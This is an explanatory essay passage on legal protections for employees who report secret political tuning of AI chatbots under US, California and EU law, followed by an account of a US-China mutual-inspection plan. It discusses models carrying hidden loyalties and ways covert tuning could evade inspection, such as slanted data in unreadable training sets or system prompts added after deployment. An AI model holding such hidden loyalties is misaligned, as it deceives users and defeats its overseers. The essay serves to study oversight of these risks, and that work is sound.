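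The text of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports of two kinds of "AI violation": any breach of federal law connected with AI, and a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers reports of security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI. A worker punished for reporting could get the job back with double back pay, and an employer could not use a contract to remove these rights.

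Whether this would protect somebody who reported hidden political tuning depends on the case:

- If a company secretly tunes a public chatbot toward a party and has never claimed that it is neutral, the tuning may break no federal law, and the employee would probably have no protection.
- If the company has told customers or a federal agency that the chatbot has no political instructions, the false statement may break consumer protection or contracting law, so the employee would probably be covered.
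- If a military system is secretly loyal to a foreign state, the danger to national security should be enough.

A specific public statement therefore does more than increase the penalty for lying. It also gives employees a violation to report.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers, but it does not list journalists. Platformer learned of the boost to Musk's tweets from insiders, and people who talk to reporters could still lose their jobs under this bill. The bill also protects only lawful acts, so it might not protect someone who reveals classified material to a person not cleared to receive it. But being able to report to any member of Congress is valuable if the executive branch ordered the tuning.

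State law offers less protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that SB 53 protects warnings about risks only if the possible harm is catastrophic, meaning it could kill or hurt over 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. A secretly partisan chatbot would normally fall far short of that. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated it, but the duties it imposes don't concern political bias. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to meet the law's computing threshold in January 2026.

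EU law is broader. Since August 2, 2026, the EU Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive, it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers need only have had reasonable cause to believe their report was true, and an employer who dismisses one has to show that the report was not the reason. The AI Office also runs an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

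An employee still needs a breach to report, and hidden political tuning might qualify if it caused the significant harm that the Act's ban on manipulation requires, or if the developer left it out of technical documents that should have described it. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks from models used only inside a company, and that the directive excludes national security matters. Both are among the areas that outsiders are least able to examine.

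The directive covers cases where the authorities themselves may be involved. Normally, whistleblowers who go public are protected only if they first reported the problem and nobody dealt with it properly. They can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the authorities are colluding with the wrongdoer. Member states have implemented this exception differently, so an employee would need local legal advice before relying on it.

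### Rival governments as inspectors

The AI 2040 plan, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development under mutual inspection, is designed to avoid relying on any one government. Companies would train advanced models only in special research data centres, where monitors from both countries would make sure the machines logged their activity. Consumer chatbots would run in separate data centres that accept only approved models.

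In the plan's preferred version, nearly all the research would be public. Anyone could request the code, prompts and written reasoning of the AI systems, or buy computing time to test partly trained models. The weights and some of the training data would stay in a database that no person could read directly. Someone who found a political slant could trace when it appeared. According to the plan, this would practically eliminate secret loyalties in the most advanced models unless the two governments colluded.

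A more limited version would keep the research behind a security barrier and publish only reports with redactions agreed by both governments. The plan gives an example of how this could fail. American companies might share a political bias with their own government, whose auditors would not want to report it, while the Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice or might not care. A rival government is a good check on tuning that threatens it, but not necessarily on tuning that affects only the other country's elections.

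Openness has a drawback here too, because leaked algorithms would help covert projects. The authors very roughly estimate that about 67 percent of new algorithms would leak under the public version and 47 percent under the limited one. They still prefer the public version because they worry more about bad decisions by governments and companies than about covert projects.

Even the public version has gaps. A developer could try to put slanted examples in the part of the training data that nobody is allowed to read, although outsiders could still test the model for their effects. The training records also would not show a system prompt that an operator added after the approved model was deployed. Detecting that would require attestation of the prompt or tests of the finished service. The scheme also depends on an agreement between two rival governments, each of which would have to let the other's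 inspectors into its most valuable data centres.
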